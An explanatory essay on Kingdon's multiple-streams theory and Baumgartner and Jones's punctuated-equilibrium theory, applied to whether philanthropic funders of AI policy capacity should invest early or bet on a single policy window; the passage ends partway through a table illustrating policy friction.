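# Policy-window theories and the funding of AI policy capacity: multiple streams, punctuated equilibrium and the case for early investment

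## AI risk funders and the idea of a policy window

A policy window is a limited period in which a government is unusually likely to take up a proposal. The political scientist John Kingdon made the idea central to his multiple-streams theory, which explains how issues and proposals reach policymakers. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones later argued, in their theory of punctuated equilibrium, that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a lot at once.

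Since the mid-2010s, a handful of philanthropic funders who worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence have paid for researchers, think tanks and advice to officials, much of it years before governments did anything substantial about AI. One defence of that spending, based on the idea of a policy window, is that openings come without much warning and close quickly, so the people and proposals need to exist beforehand. This argument is easily extended to a much stronger claim, that one brief opening is coming, that no later one will matter as much, and that money and staff should therefore go to that one. This single-window bet needs more support than the case for early preparation does.

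### What it means to be on the agenda

Officials have time for only a small fraction of the issues they could usefully attend to. The textbook chapter *Agenda-setting*, on the European Union, defines the political agenda as the set of issues that policy-makers give serious attention to. Kingdon's definition, quoted in *Global health in the European Union*, is slightly wider because it also covers the attention of people around officials. This addition is useful to a funder because advisers, committee staff and the experts whom officials phone are the people it can most easily train or employ.

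The chapter's running example is obesity. The European Commission published a consultation paper on the subject on 8 December 2005, and more concrete proposals followed in May 2007. Obesity and related illnesses had been apparent long before 2005, so the severity of the problem does not explain the date. The political agenda is distinct from the media agenda and the public agenda (the issues citizens find important). Health specialists and officials brought obesity to the Commission while the public paid little attention, so public pressure does not explain the date either. The political scientists Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Ross called this route "inside access". They distinguished it from campaigns that start with groups in society, and from cases where leaders pick an issue first and then seek public support.

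Attention is necessary for government action but far from sufficient. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats it as a separate puzzle why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach the agenda. Attention also doesn't determine which response governments choose. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western governments had little choice but to address terrorism, though they could still interpret the attacks as the work of a small network of extremists or as an assault on Western civilisation by a global movement. The second interpretation prevailed, and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq were among the results. It suddenly became easier to argue for stronger law enforcement and much harder to argue for privacy. *Public health policy and walking in England* describes a policy window as a juncture at which people can seize an opportunity for major change,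 and the terrorism case shows that those people may be advocates of rival policies.

### AI governance and its funders

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, published *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, local and global, that will affect how the development and deployment of AI turn out for society. This includes a company's internal rules for releasing a model, which it can write without any legislature noticing, so theories about government attention apply to only part of the field. Within this broad definition, Open Philanthropy cared mainly about "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution, and about the catastrophes such software might cause.

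The funder has changed its name several times, which makes the documents confusing. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were launching a foundation called Good Ventures and sought advice from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for unusually effective charities. Together they set up GiveWell Labs to investigate promising causes of any kind. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and later ran the new organisation as chief executive, announced its next name in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* in August 2014. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*.

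Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown fast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Those totals do not show governance separately. The closest thing to a governance figure is in a summer 2026 recruitment page, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which told applicants that new AI policy grantmakers would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year and sometimes substantially more.

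The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, lists the other large funders' expected giving for the year: the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), Longview Philanthropy ($200 million), Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation (about $100 million each) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($64 million). Many of these figures are best guesses, and they cover AI safety as a whole. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reported that Humanity AI, a separate group of ten foundations, has committed $500 million over five years to reducing AI developers' control over the technology.

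These funders rely heavily on the same few donors. Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's founding donor, provided the rest. A few people's beliefs about how many policy windows remain therefore strongly influence the whole field's budget, and if those beliefs are wrong, little independent money is available to compensate.

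### What policy capacity consists of

Policy capacity means the people, organisations, relationships and worked-out proposals that let a group act when the government turns its attention to an issue. It interests philanthropists because governments spend far more than foundations. In *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky reasoned that a small percentage change in government spending could justify a very large grant, but warned that there were unlikely to be proven, repeatable ways to bring about such a change.

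In its 2020 account Open Philanthropy described four kinds of work that it paid for:

- Research, for instance at GovAI, a centre then at Oxford University, on how AI may develop and which policy goals would actually help.
- Advocacy for the few goals the funder had become convinced of, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.
- Field-building, through scholarships and career advice for people who might go into AI policy, and through institutions and professional networks for them to join.
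- Training and advice for governments and companies, from bodies such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center in Washington.

These purchases take different amounts of time to become useful. A commissioned paper can be ready in months, but a scholarship holder may need several years to reach a post where others ask for their opinion, and a think tank needs time to earn officials' trust. Most of this spending looks like preparation for the inside-access route, in which specialists and officials develop an issue between themselves.

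The same account lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020. Open Philanthropy roughly estimates that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. Of those 22, 14 date from 2020. Some capacity building did happen early, but by number of grants, much of it was only starting around 2020.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the potential benefits with a case from outside AI. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, and Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within about three to four weeks, and Carter helped draft the bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. The case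 includes every element of policy capacity, including the personal introduction. But Carter recalled, in a passage Open Philanthropy reproduces in a footnote, that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so it is hard to say how much the foundations' money added. Open Philanthropy presented the episode as an example of how large the effects of technology governance can be, and said it was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons.

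Funders invested in capacity rather than campaigning for a particular law partly because they often could not tell whether a given law would do good. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this sign uncertainty and showed how it lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 40 units. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls by half, to 20 units.

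Policy capacity has an advantage over a campaign for a fixed proposal, because researchers and institutions can change their positions before a policy window opens. The advantage is limited, since well-trained people with good contacts can also get a bad law passed.

Funders still use much the same vocabulary. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney, who took over its work on US AI policy in July 2026, described philanthropy's task as keeping "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room". But the method has become more active. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by the organisation's AI grantmaking staff, describes how they identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the new organisation start quickly, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.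 Ordinary applicants could respond to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026 and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Nobody knows how long a policy window will take to open, and the wait may outlast these grants, so the capacity they fund will last only if someone keeps renewing them.

### Five claims inside the window argument

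The window argument contains several claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

1. Policy changes in bursts. Most years bring small adjustments, and large changes crowd into a few short periods.
2. Nobody can date the bursts in advance. At best this is true of some of them, because elections follow a calendar, and *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* counts the renewal of an existing government programme among the openings.
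3. The bursts are short. They need to be short compared with the time it takes to prepare, whatever that is in months. *Agenda-setting of tobacco control policy in Iran* advises policy entrepreneurs, the people who invest time, reputation or money in getting a proposal adopted, to seize an open window immediately.
4. Groups that prepared gain most. If nobody is there to join a problem and a proposal to a favourable political moment, *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* warns of a high risk of losing the opportunity.
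5. Only one burst will matter. Later ones will not come, or will come too late to change much.

(The health-policy papers behind claims 3 and 4 are restating Kingdon's framework at those points, so they show what people take from the theory and are no test of it.)

If the first four claims are true, a funder should support organisations before a burst of policy-making begins, even though it does not know when that will be, and keep supporting them until then. Organisations need time to hire and make plans, as Coefficient Giving observed when explaining why money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If a funder waits for the burst, the organisations it funds will still be recruiting when the burst ends. This reasoning does not depend on how many bursts there will be, but early capacity is worth more if there are several, because a team that fails in the first can try again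 in the second with better contacts and a revised proposal.

The first four claims can justify early spending, but they don't guarantee that it will be worthwhile. Staff leave and proposals become outdated, so a long enough wait can outweigh the benefits of preparing early. The prepared group also has to be right about what it wants.

A funder who makes the single-window bet instead uses up most of its money and staff on one expected opening, leaving little for any later one. That is a bad plan if later openings matter about as much, even if policy change comes in brief bursts. The bet therefore depends on claim 5, that only one burst will matter. It is also hard to reconcile with claim 2, because a funder who cannot predict when bursts will happen will have trouble knowing which one to bet on.

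Defending the bet probably requires finding the missing premise outside the study of ordinary politics. One candidate is a technological deadline. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a law passed after that may be too late. Another is lock-in, where the first major statute fixes the institutions and the terms of debate so firmly that later openings change little. Both are matters of degree. If the next burst of policy change will matter somewhat more than later ones, a funder should spend more on it but can still keep a good deal in reserve.

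Coefficient Giving seems to be leaning toward a near-term window without betting everything on it. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. According to the September 2026 post, most of the work is worth doing even if the technology takes longer. On its recruitment page for US AI policy, Coefficient Giving asked for people who could build support that "survives changes in power", which suggests it doesn't think only one political moment counts.

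The five claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The two theories give reasons to expect bursts that are brief and hard to predict. Funders' documents show what the funders believed and where those beliefs came from, but not whether they were true. Case studies can follow a prepared proposal into law step by step, so they provide evidence on claim 4, that preparation pays off. But researchers tend to study windows that opened, and groups that prepared for years without success leave fewer records. Statistics on budgets, agendas and lobbying are better suited to claim 1, since they cover quiet years as well as dramatic ones. Claim 5 is the hardest to test because it concerns the future. The record of AI policy since 2016 can at least show whether attention to AI has come once or several times, and a calculation can show how much more important the next window would have to be than all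 later ones to justify spending the whole budget on it.

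## Kingdon's multiple-streams theory

Kingdon set out his theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984, updated edition 2013). He was more interested in why officials take some subjects seriously and neglect others, and in how they arrive at the few proposals they consider, than in the final vote.

Each year from 1976 to 1979, Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and researchers. He conducted 247 interviews in total, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He also wrote 23 case studies, including some of proposals that made no progress. The yearly interviews let him follow subjects as they gained and lost attention, so he relied less on memory. But these are insiders' accounts of two policy fields in one government over four years,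 so they are much better evidence of how a policy window works than of how often one opens.

### The garbage-can model

Kingdon adapted his theory from a model of decision-making in universities and similar organisations. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, studied what they called organised anarchies. Members of these organisations have vague or conflicting goals, don't fully understand how their organisation works, and drift in and out of decisions depending on what else they have to do.

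In Cohen and colleagues' model of organisations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive separately. They compared an occasion for choice, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill, to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The solution may well come before the problem. For example, someone who wants the organisation to have a computer will look for a task, such as payroll, to justify buying one. Cohen and colleagues thought decisions were often poorly described by the conventional view, in which an organisation notices a problem, lists the options, compares their consequences and picks one.

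They turned this into a computer simulation that ran for twenty periods, with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers. Together the decision makers supply 5.5 units of energy per period, of which 60% is effective, so the organisation has 20 × 5.5 × 0.6 = 66 units to spend over the run. Each problem needs 1.1 units under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one. The organisation makes a choice once it has spent enough energy on it to cover all the problems attached to it. In every period, each decision maker and each problem moves to whichever available choice is closest to completion.

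Under the heavy load, the twenty problems need all 66 of the organisation's units, so it can solve them all only if it wastes nothing. The simulated organisations often made a choice before any problem was attached to it, or after its problems had moved to another choice. An important problem gets no priority over a trivial one unless the organisation's structure happens to favour it.

Kingdon kept the separate streams and the emphasis on timing. Signé notes that Kingdon combined participants and choice opportunities into a single politics stream, reducing the four streams to three.

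### The three streams

The **problem stream** contains the conditions that people have come to think government should do something about. Plenty of bad conditions never get that far. Kingdon described three ways in which they do:

- Indicators are figures that officials and researchers monitor. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of doctors reporting more opioid deaths in the early 2000s.
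- Focusing events are sudden events, such as disasters, that draw attention to a problem. Hurricane Katrina exposed how badly prepared all levels of American government were, and Congress then allowed the federal emergency agency to move resources before a storm without waiting for other governments to ask.
- Feedback is what officials learn from programmes they already run, through complaints, evaluations and overspending.

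How people interpret a condition affects which remedies look reasonable. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), an essay that applies the theory to AI, gives an example that Kingdon also used. A city that sees disabled people's access to transport as a transport problem can buy some special vans, but if it sees access as a civil rights problem, it may have to rebuild its buses and subways. Kingdon thought focusing events had most effect when they confirmed an existing suspicion that something was wrong. Signé reports later work by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

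The **policy stream** contains the proposals that specialists develop. These specialists include academics, committee staff, civil servants and analysts at interest groups, and they mostly know each other's work. Kingdon called their pool of ideas a "policy primeval soup" because proposals circulate, collide and combine in it, and most don't survive. A proposal is more likely to survive if specialists think it could actually be implemented (technical feasibility), if it fits their values, and if they expect its cost to be tolerable and the public and politicians to accept it. This process leaves a short list of proposals that specialists take seriously, but the best proposal may not be on it, since an excellent idea may be too expensive or offend too many influential people.

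The **politics stream** consists of the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and changes of personnel in government. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean roughly what officials sense the country will tolerate, an impression they get from politicians, journalists and activists as well as from polls. Broad public support may therefore achieve little. A Maricopa Community Colleges chapter cites polls in which more than 90% of Americans supported universal background checks for gun buyers, which Congress has not enacted. An election can do more because it changes who decides. The chapter gives the example of the 2017 tax law, which a Republican Congress passed after Donald Trump's election.

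Specialists in the policy stream mainly try to persuade each other, whereas people in the politics stream bargain. A think tank that is good at persuasion may be quite bad at bargaining.

### Softening up and coupling

A new proposal usually needs years of softening up before people accept it. Its supporters give speeches, write papers, hold hearings and introduce bills they don't expect to pass. They revise the proposal as objections come in, and the people who will later decide on it get used to the idea. Kingdon believed that a proposal without this preparation would probably fail even at a favourable moment.

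Coupling is the joining of a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment. Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the list of subjects officials are paying attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to act on. A problem or a political change alone can put a subject on the governmental agenda, but a subject is much more likely to reach the decision agenda when all three streams join.

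Two of Kingdon's transport cases illustrate coupling. Supporters of urban mass transit presented largely the same proposal first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortage. In the other case, barge companies used federal waterways without paying, although presidents had asked for user charges for decades. In the late 1970s the companies wanted a replacement for an ageing lock and dam on the Mississippi, and Senator Pete Domenici made the charges a condition of getting it. Congress approved both in 1978.

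Domenici acted as what Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of entrepreneurs as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon thought the successful ones had some claim to a hearing (expertise, for example, or a large membership), good connections or negotiating skill, and above all persistence. He rated entrepreneurs as very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 cases and unimportant in only three. Entrepreneurs were therefore common in his sample, but the ratings don't measure how much they changed the outcome, since persistent people also back many proposals that fail.

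### How policy windows open and close

Kingdon borrowed the word "window" from space flight. A rocket to another planet has to leave while the planets are suitably aligned, and if it misses the date it has to wait for the next alignment. (Steffen Brunner's 2008 article on German emissions trading, among the works in *Policy Windows*, uses the comparison too.)

A window can open in the problem stream or in the politics stream. After a bridge collapses, officials have a problem and look for a proposal to go with it. After a change of government, new ministers or cabinet secretaries often arrive with an ideology and favoured proposals, and look for problems that would justify them. The political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis later called the first pattern consequential coupling and the second doctrinal coupling. The two call for different preparation, because a technical fix for bridge failures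 may be useful to any government after a collapse, while a proposal that relies on a change of government has to appeal to the people who won.

Some windows open on a schedule. Governments pass budgets every year, and many American programmes expire unless Congress renews them, so a committee may know several years ahead when it will next have to write a highway bill. Elections are also scheduled, although their results are uncertain. A disaster or a resignation can open a window at any time. In a 1998 study of Canadian federal politics, Michael Howlett sorted windows by how predictable they were, from routine political events such as elections to random crises. In between were openings that individual politicians chose to create and openings that drew in related issues. Even a scheduled window is only partly predictable, because knowing when a programme is due for renewal does little to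 predict whether Congress will want to change anything.

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close:

- Participants feel they have dealt with the problem, because they have passed a law or made some other decision.
- They fail to get any action, and become unwilling to spend more time on it.
- The event that opened the window passes. Maricopa Community Colleges notes that public interest generally fades within a month of a mass shooting, which is much less time than Congress usually needs to write a law.
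- The people who made the window possible leave their posts.
- Nobody has a proposal ready.

Advance preparation directly addresses the last of these and may help with the second, but it does nothing about the departure of a sympathetic minister. The first is more awkward for a funder, since a weak law can close a window as effectively as a strong one. If officials believe they have dealt with AI by setting up an advisory body, they may not return to the subject for some time.

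### From aviation to trucking

Kingdon used the term "spillover" for how success on one issue affects the prospects of neighbouring issues, and transport deregulation is one of his main examples. In the early 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly which routes and controlled their fares. The Interstate Commerce Commission had similar powers over trucking and railways. Many economists had argued for years that these controls raised prices and protected existing companies, so the policy stream already contained a fairly complete proposal.

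Airline deregulation became politically attractive in the mid-1970s, when voters were worried about inflation and increasingly distrustful of government. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation in 1975, and Presidents Ford and Carter both supported reform. In 1977 Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978.

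Trucking looked harder to deregulate, because the trucking companies and the Teamsters union benefited from the existing rules and had a lot of political influence. Yet Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in July 1980 and a railway act that October. According to Kingdon, success spreads this way because politicians want to repeat a formula that has worked, advocates can point to the precedent, and the winning coalition can be used again.

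Spillover is a plausible explanation, but the sequence alone doesn't establish it. The same president, economists and distrust of government contributed to all three laws, so trucking reform might have passed even if the airline bill had failed. The Interstate Commerce Commission had also begun to relax its own rules before the 1980 act. With so few cases, it's hard to distinguish spillover from a common cause.

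If Kingdon is right, the first window in a field matters beyond its immediate result, because it improves the odds in later ones. That is a reason to take the first window seriously, but not to spend everything on it. A group that had used up its resources on airline deregulation in 1978 would have been poorly placed to help with trucking less than two years later.

### Objections and replies

Critics have long doubted that the streams are independent. Many people work in more than one of them, and specialists write proposals with politicians' reactions in mind. Kingdon's criteria for a proposal's survival include those expected reactions, so the policy stream can't be wholly separate from the politics stream. Signé gives the more recent example of large technology companies, which Khanal and colleagues (2025) described as influencing all the streams at once.

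The theory's defenders mostly concede part of this. Cohen and colleagues had written that their streams were "not completely independent", and Kingdon accepted in his second edition that there are links between the streams before a window opens. Zahariadis treats independence as a working assumption. Its advantage is that researchers then have to check whether a proposal was a response to a problem, rather than assume it was. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, made the related criticism that Kingdon left it unclear which actors make up each stream. They associated the problem stream with communities of experts, the policy stream with groups attached to a particular policy tool, and the politics stream with coalitions of advocates.

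The reply answers the objection for research, but only partly for anyone planning a campaign. If well-connected people can influence several streams, they don't have to wait for a window. Signé describes work by Johannesson and Qvist (2020) on how entrepreneurs create favourable conditions by controlling who takes part in a decision, or by asking for commitments in small steps before the full scope of a change is visible. Kingdon compares entrepreneurs to surfers, who can ride a wave but can't make one, which probably understates what they can do in a small, obscure policy area.

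Another weakness is that Kingdon concentrated on agendas and said less about how governments adopt policies. Several scholars have extended the theory, and Signé summarises their work. Zahariadis argued that the streams have to stay joined through the decision itself. Nicole Herweg and colleagues (2015) divided the process into two couplings. In the first, the agenda window, entrepreneurs bring problems and policies together to produce a proposal. In the second, the decision window, they try to get it adopted, and vetoes and party numbers matter a good deal. Øvald (2024) thinks the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something, and politicians then have to negotiate the policy. Howlett and colleagues (2015) added two streams to cover the whole policy process, including implementation.

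Under these revisions, preparation appears to take longer and cost more than in the simple version of the theory. An organisation may need to pay researchers before the agenda window and negotiators during the decision window. If it spends its whole budget on getting attention, it could get its issue onto the agenda but fail to get the decision it wants.

The most serious objection to the theory is probably that it cannot predict anything. A handbook chapter, *John W. Kingdon*, describes coupling and the window as potentially the most theoretically difficult parts of Kingdon's book. After a law has passed, researchers can easily find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood, and conclude that a window had opened. Unless they can recognise a window without knowing the result, the explanation is circular. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who wrote a guide to research with the theory, acknowledge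 the criticism that its users define and measure its concepts inconsistently.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) tried to fix this by proposing factors that should make a subject more likely to reach the agenda. As Signé reports them, these include a sudden change in an indicator, a proposal with an acceptable budgetary cost, a governing party that "owns" the issue, and weak organised opposition. They also proposed measuring a window's size and duration. Researchers can observe most of these things in advance, so the propositions can be tested, which is an improvement. But the propositions only help predict which subjects are more likely to advance. A funder trying to time its spending would also want to know the month in which a bridge will collapse or a minister will resign, and the propositions can't predict that.

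### The theory and the five claims

Kingdon's theory only partly supports the claim that policy changes in bursts. He thought that subjects could rise suddenly on the agenda, but that specialists usually developed proposals gradually, by recombining ideas they already knew. So a burst of legislation can follow a long period in which the policy stream changed slowly and few people outside it noticed.

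Kingdon also partly supports the claim that nobody can predict when bursts of policy change will happen. "Brief and unpredictable" fits the window after a disaster but not a budget cycle. A funder can plan for a scheduled renewal several years ahead and keep some money for surprises, and nothing in the theory implies that the surprises matter more.

Kingdon held that policy windows are short, though he set no standard length. There may be exceptions. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Zahariadis relaxed this assumption and asked whether policy can change when a window stays open continuously. He used American national security policy as a case of a disruption that casts a "long shadow". If some windows stay open for years, a group that starts late still has a chance to use them.

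The claim that prepared groups gain most is close to the centre of the theory, but research alone is weak preparation. Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, reproduces advice that funders who pay for work on defining a problem are more likely to succeed if they also pay for advocacy of proposals linked to that problem. By this standard, the mixture of research, advocacy and training that Open Philanthropy described in 2020 makes more sense than a larger budget for papers would have.

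Kingdon contradicts the claim that only one burst will matter, at least as a general rule. He thought that windows were scarce, but that people who miss one "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Maricopa Community Colleges quote from his book. National health insurance is an example. It was one of his cases from the Carter years, when it failed. The second edition of his book added Bill Clinton's attempt, which collapsed in 1994, and the later epilogue covers the health reform that Barack Obama signed in 2010.

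The window for health reform reopened more than fifteen years after Clinton's failure. A group that expects to campaign for decades can wait that long, but for a funder who expects transformative AI within five years, a window that recurs every fifteen is practically the same as a single window. Kingdon's theory includes no estimate of the interval between windows, and the interval varies, since trucking deregulation followed aviation deregulation in under two years.

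## Punctuated-equilibrium theory

Kingdon's four years of interviews could not show how often an issue returns to the agenda. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) proposed to follow eight American issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse, over periods of 50 to 80 years. The resulting book appeared in 1993 as *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*.

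Their sources included newspaper and magazine articles, congressional hearings, regulations, share prices and a directory of interest groups. They also collected figures on the underlying social or economic problem, which they called "reality checks", to see whether attention rose because the problem was getting worse, but often the problem had hardly changed.

Baumgartner and Jones concluded that the same institutions produce both long quiet periods and sudden changes in policy. Their fullest example is civilian nuclear power in the United States.

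### The rise and fall of a policy monopoly

A policy monopoly is a small set of actors and institutions that controls an issue and sustains one accepted way of seeing it. Jones and Baumgartner (2010) write in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* that it has an identifiable institutional structure, which limits who can take part, and a powerful supporting idea, preferably one like progress or economic growth that no serious politician will oppose.

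Congress created the nuclear institutions soon after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the five-member Atomic Energy Commission and, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the technology almost entirely under government control. Congress also gave one joint committee what Power Magazine calls "exclusive jurisdiction" over atomic power. A second act, in 1954, allowed private companies into the industry.

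The supporting idea was the policy image, the prevailing public understanding of an issue, which mixes facts with emotion. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear plants to produce electricity "too cheap to meter". Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) also lists jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil among the attractions. Because the image was so positive, most politicians were happy to leave the details to the commission, the industry and a few members of Congress.

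A monopoly of this kind resists change through negative feedback. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this to a thermostat, which puts out more heat when the room cools and so keeps it at about the same temperature. Someone who complained about a reactor would mostly be complaining to people who believed in reactors, and they could respond by adjusting a safety requirement. Experts also discourage outsiders by insisting that the questions are too technical for them. Policy still changes, but slowly and in the direction it was already going.

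The image of nuclear power began to change in the late 1960s, when environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised concerns about safety. The scientists probably mattered a good deal, because it is hard to defer to experts who disagree in public. During the 1970s negative articles came to outnumber positive ones. Opponents could interest people who had previously stayed out of the subject by drawing attention to facts about accidents and the environment, without having to convert the industry or even dispute its figures.

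Those people worked in other venues. A venue is an institution that can make authoritative decisions on an issue, such as a court, a congressional committee or a state government. Venue change occurs when an issue moves to a new venue or comes under several at once. Opponents used the public hearings on reactor licences. They could also invoke the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing rules did not comply with it. More congressional committees took an interest, and state and local governments used planning law to delay construction.

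A change of venue also changes which skills are useful. Jones and Baumgartner point out that technical expertise and inside contacts may be of little use in an emotional public campaign. An organisation that had spent the 1950s building relationships with the Atomic Energy Commission would have had excellent policy capacity in 1954, but much of it would have been of little use by 1974. But a group that loses in one venue can try another without waiting for the national mood to change.

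By this point the process had become one of positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. Critical articles give a committee a reason to hold hearings, the hearings give journalists something to write about, and other politicians notice that the subject is attracting attention. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, quotes a formula by MacLeod, a contributor to a volume that Baumgartner and Jones edited, which helps to explain the acceleration:

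Probability of challenging the status quo = strength of preference × perceived chance of success + an error term

If a group's strength of preference is 0.8 and it thinks it has a 10% chance of success, the probability that it will act is 8%, ignoring the error term. If early victories by others raise the perceived chance of success to 50%, the probability that the group will act rises to 40%, even though its preference is no stronger.

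Finally, the burst produces new institutions. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion of the industry to a separate agency, and abolished the joint committee in 1977. Baumgartner and Jones called this "subsystem collapse". In the passage from their 1991 article reproduced in the blog post *Subsystem collapse*, they apply the term to changes that let an industry's opponents intrude in policymaking in critical ways, and they say there are degrees of collapse.

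Cairney, writing in 2011, dates the last commissioning of a new American nuclear plant to 1977, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. (Two new reactors in Georgia have since entered service, in 2023 and 2024.) The accident therefore confirmed a change that was already well under way, and a group that got involved only afterwards would have missed most of it.

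An obvious rival explanation is that nuclear power became a bad investment. High construction costs and disappointing electricity demand in the 1970s would have discouraged utilities whatever the public thought. But politics also affected the costs. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had greatly affected both licensing and costs. She traced this to the regulators' inability to settle how much risk society should accept.

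France had cancelled only two plants by around 2000 and got more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power, so the accident did not doom the industry everywhere. But France differed from the United States in many ways, including having a dominant state-owned utility, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of venues. Baumgartner and Jones seem to explain how opponents of nuclear power gained a say in decisions about it, but leave open how many plants American utilities would have built if those opponents had been kept out.

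### Scarce attention

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner gave a more general explanation that doesn't require a policy monopoly. They began with bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. Governments receive far more information than they can use. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic explain in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* that the scarce resource is attention.

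A government can handle thousands of issues in parallel by giving each to a group of specialists, but Congress and the president consider major issues only one or a few at a time. The specialists mostly lack the authority or the inclination to make large changes on their own, so most problems get less of a response than the information about them would justify. When a problem does reach Congress and the president, they may respond more strongly than the latest news would justify, because they are making up for earlier inaction and because everyone else is suddenly interested too.

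This can happen without anyone's values changing. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) give the example, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, of a policy that promotes economic growth but harms human rights. Officials may care about both, but if they have been thinking mainly about growth and a scandal draws their attention to rights, they may reverse the policy. Jones called this a serial shift.

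American crime policy shows the mechanism on a larger scale. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together, at a time of major urban disorder. Crime itself was also rising, so the concern had a real basis. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot identify which of the three forms of attention was the primary cause, since each reinforced the others. Afterwards the three stopped moving together, and specialists regained control of the issue.

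### A small model of friction

Friction is resistance that holds back a response until pressure passes a threshold. It is partly cognitive, because people stick with their existing view of a problem, and partly institutional, because a new law needs agreement from committees, both chambers and the president.

Suppose, for example, that pressure for a policy change grows by 2 units every year as complaints go unanswered and figures worsen. Policy stays the same while the accumulated pressure is below 10 units. When the pressure reaches 10, policy changes by 10 units and the pressure returns to zero.

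| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pressure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stored pressure before any change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
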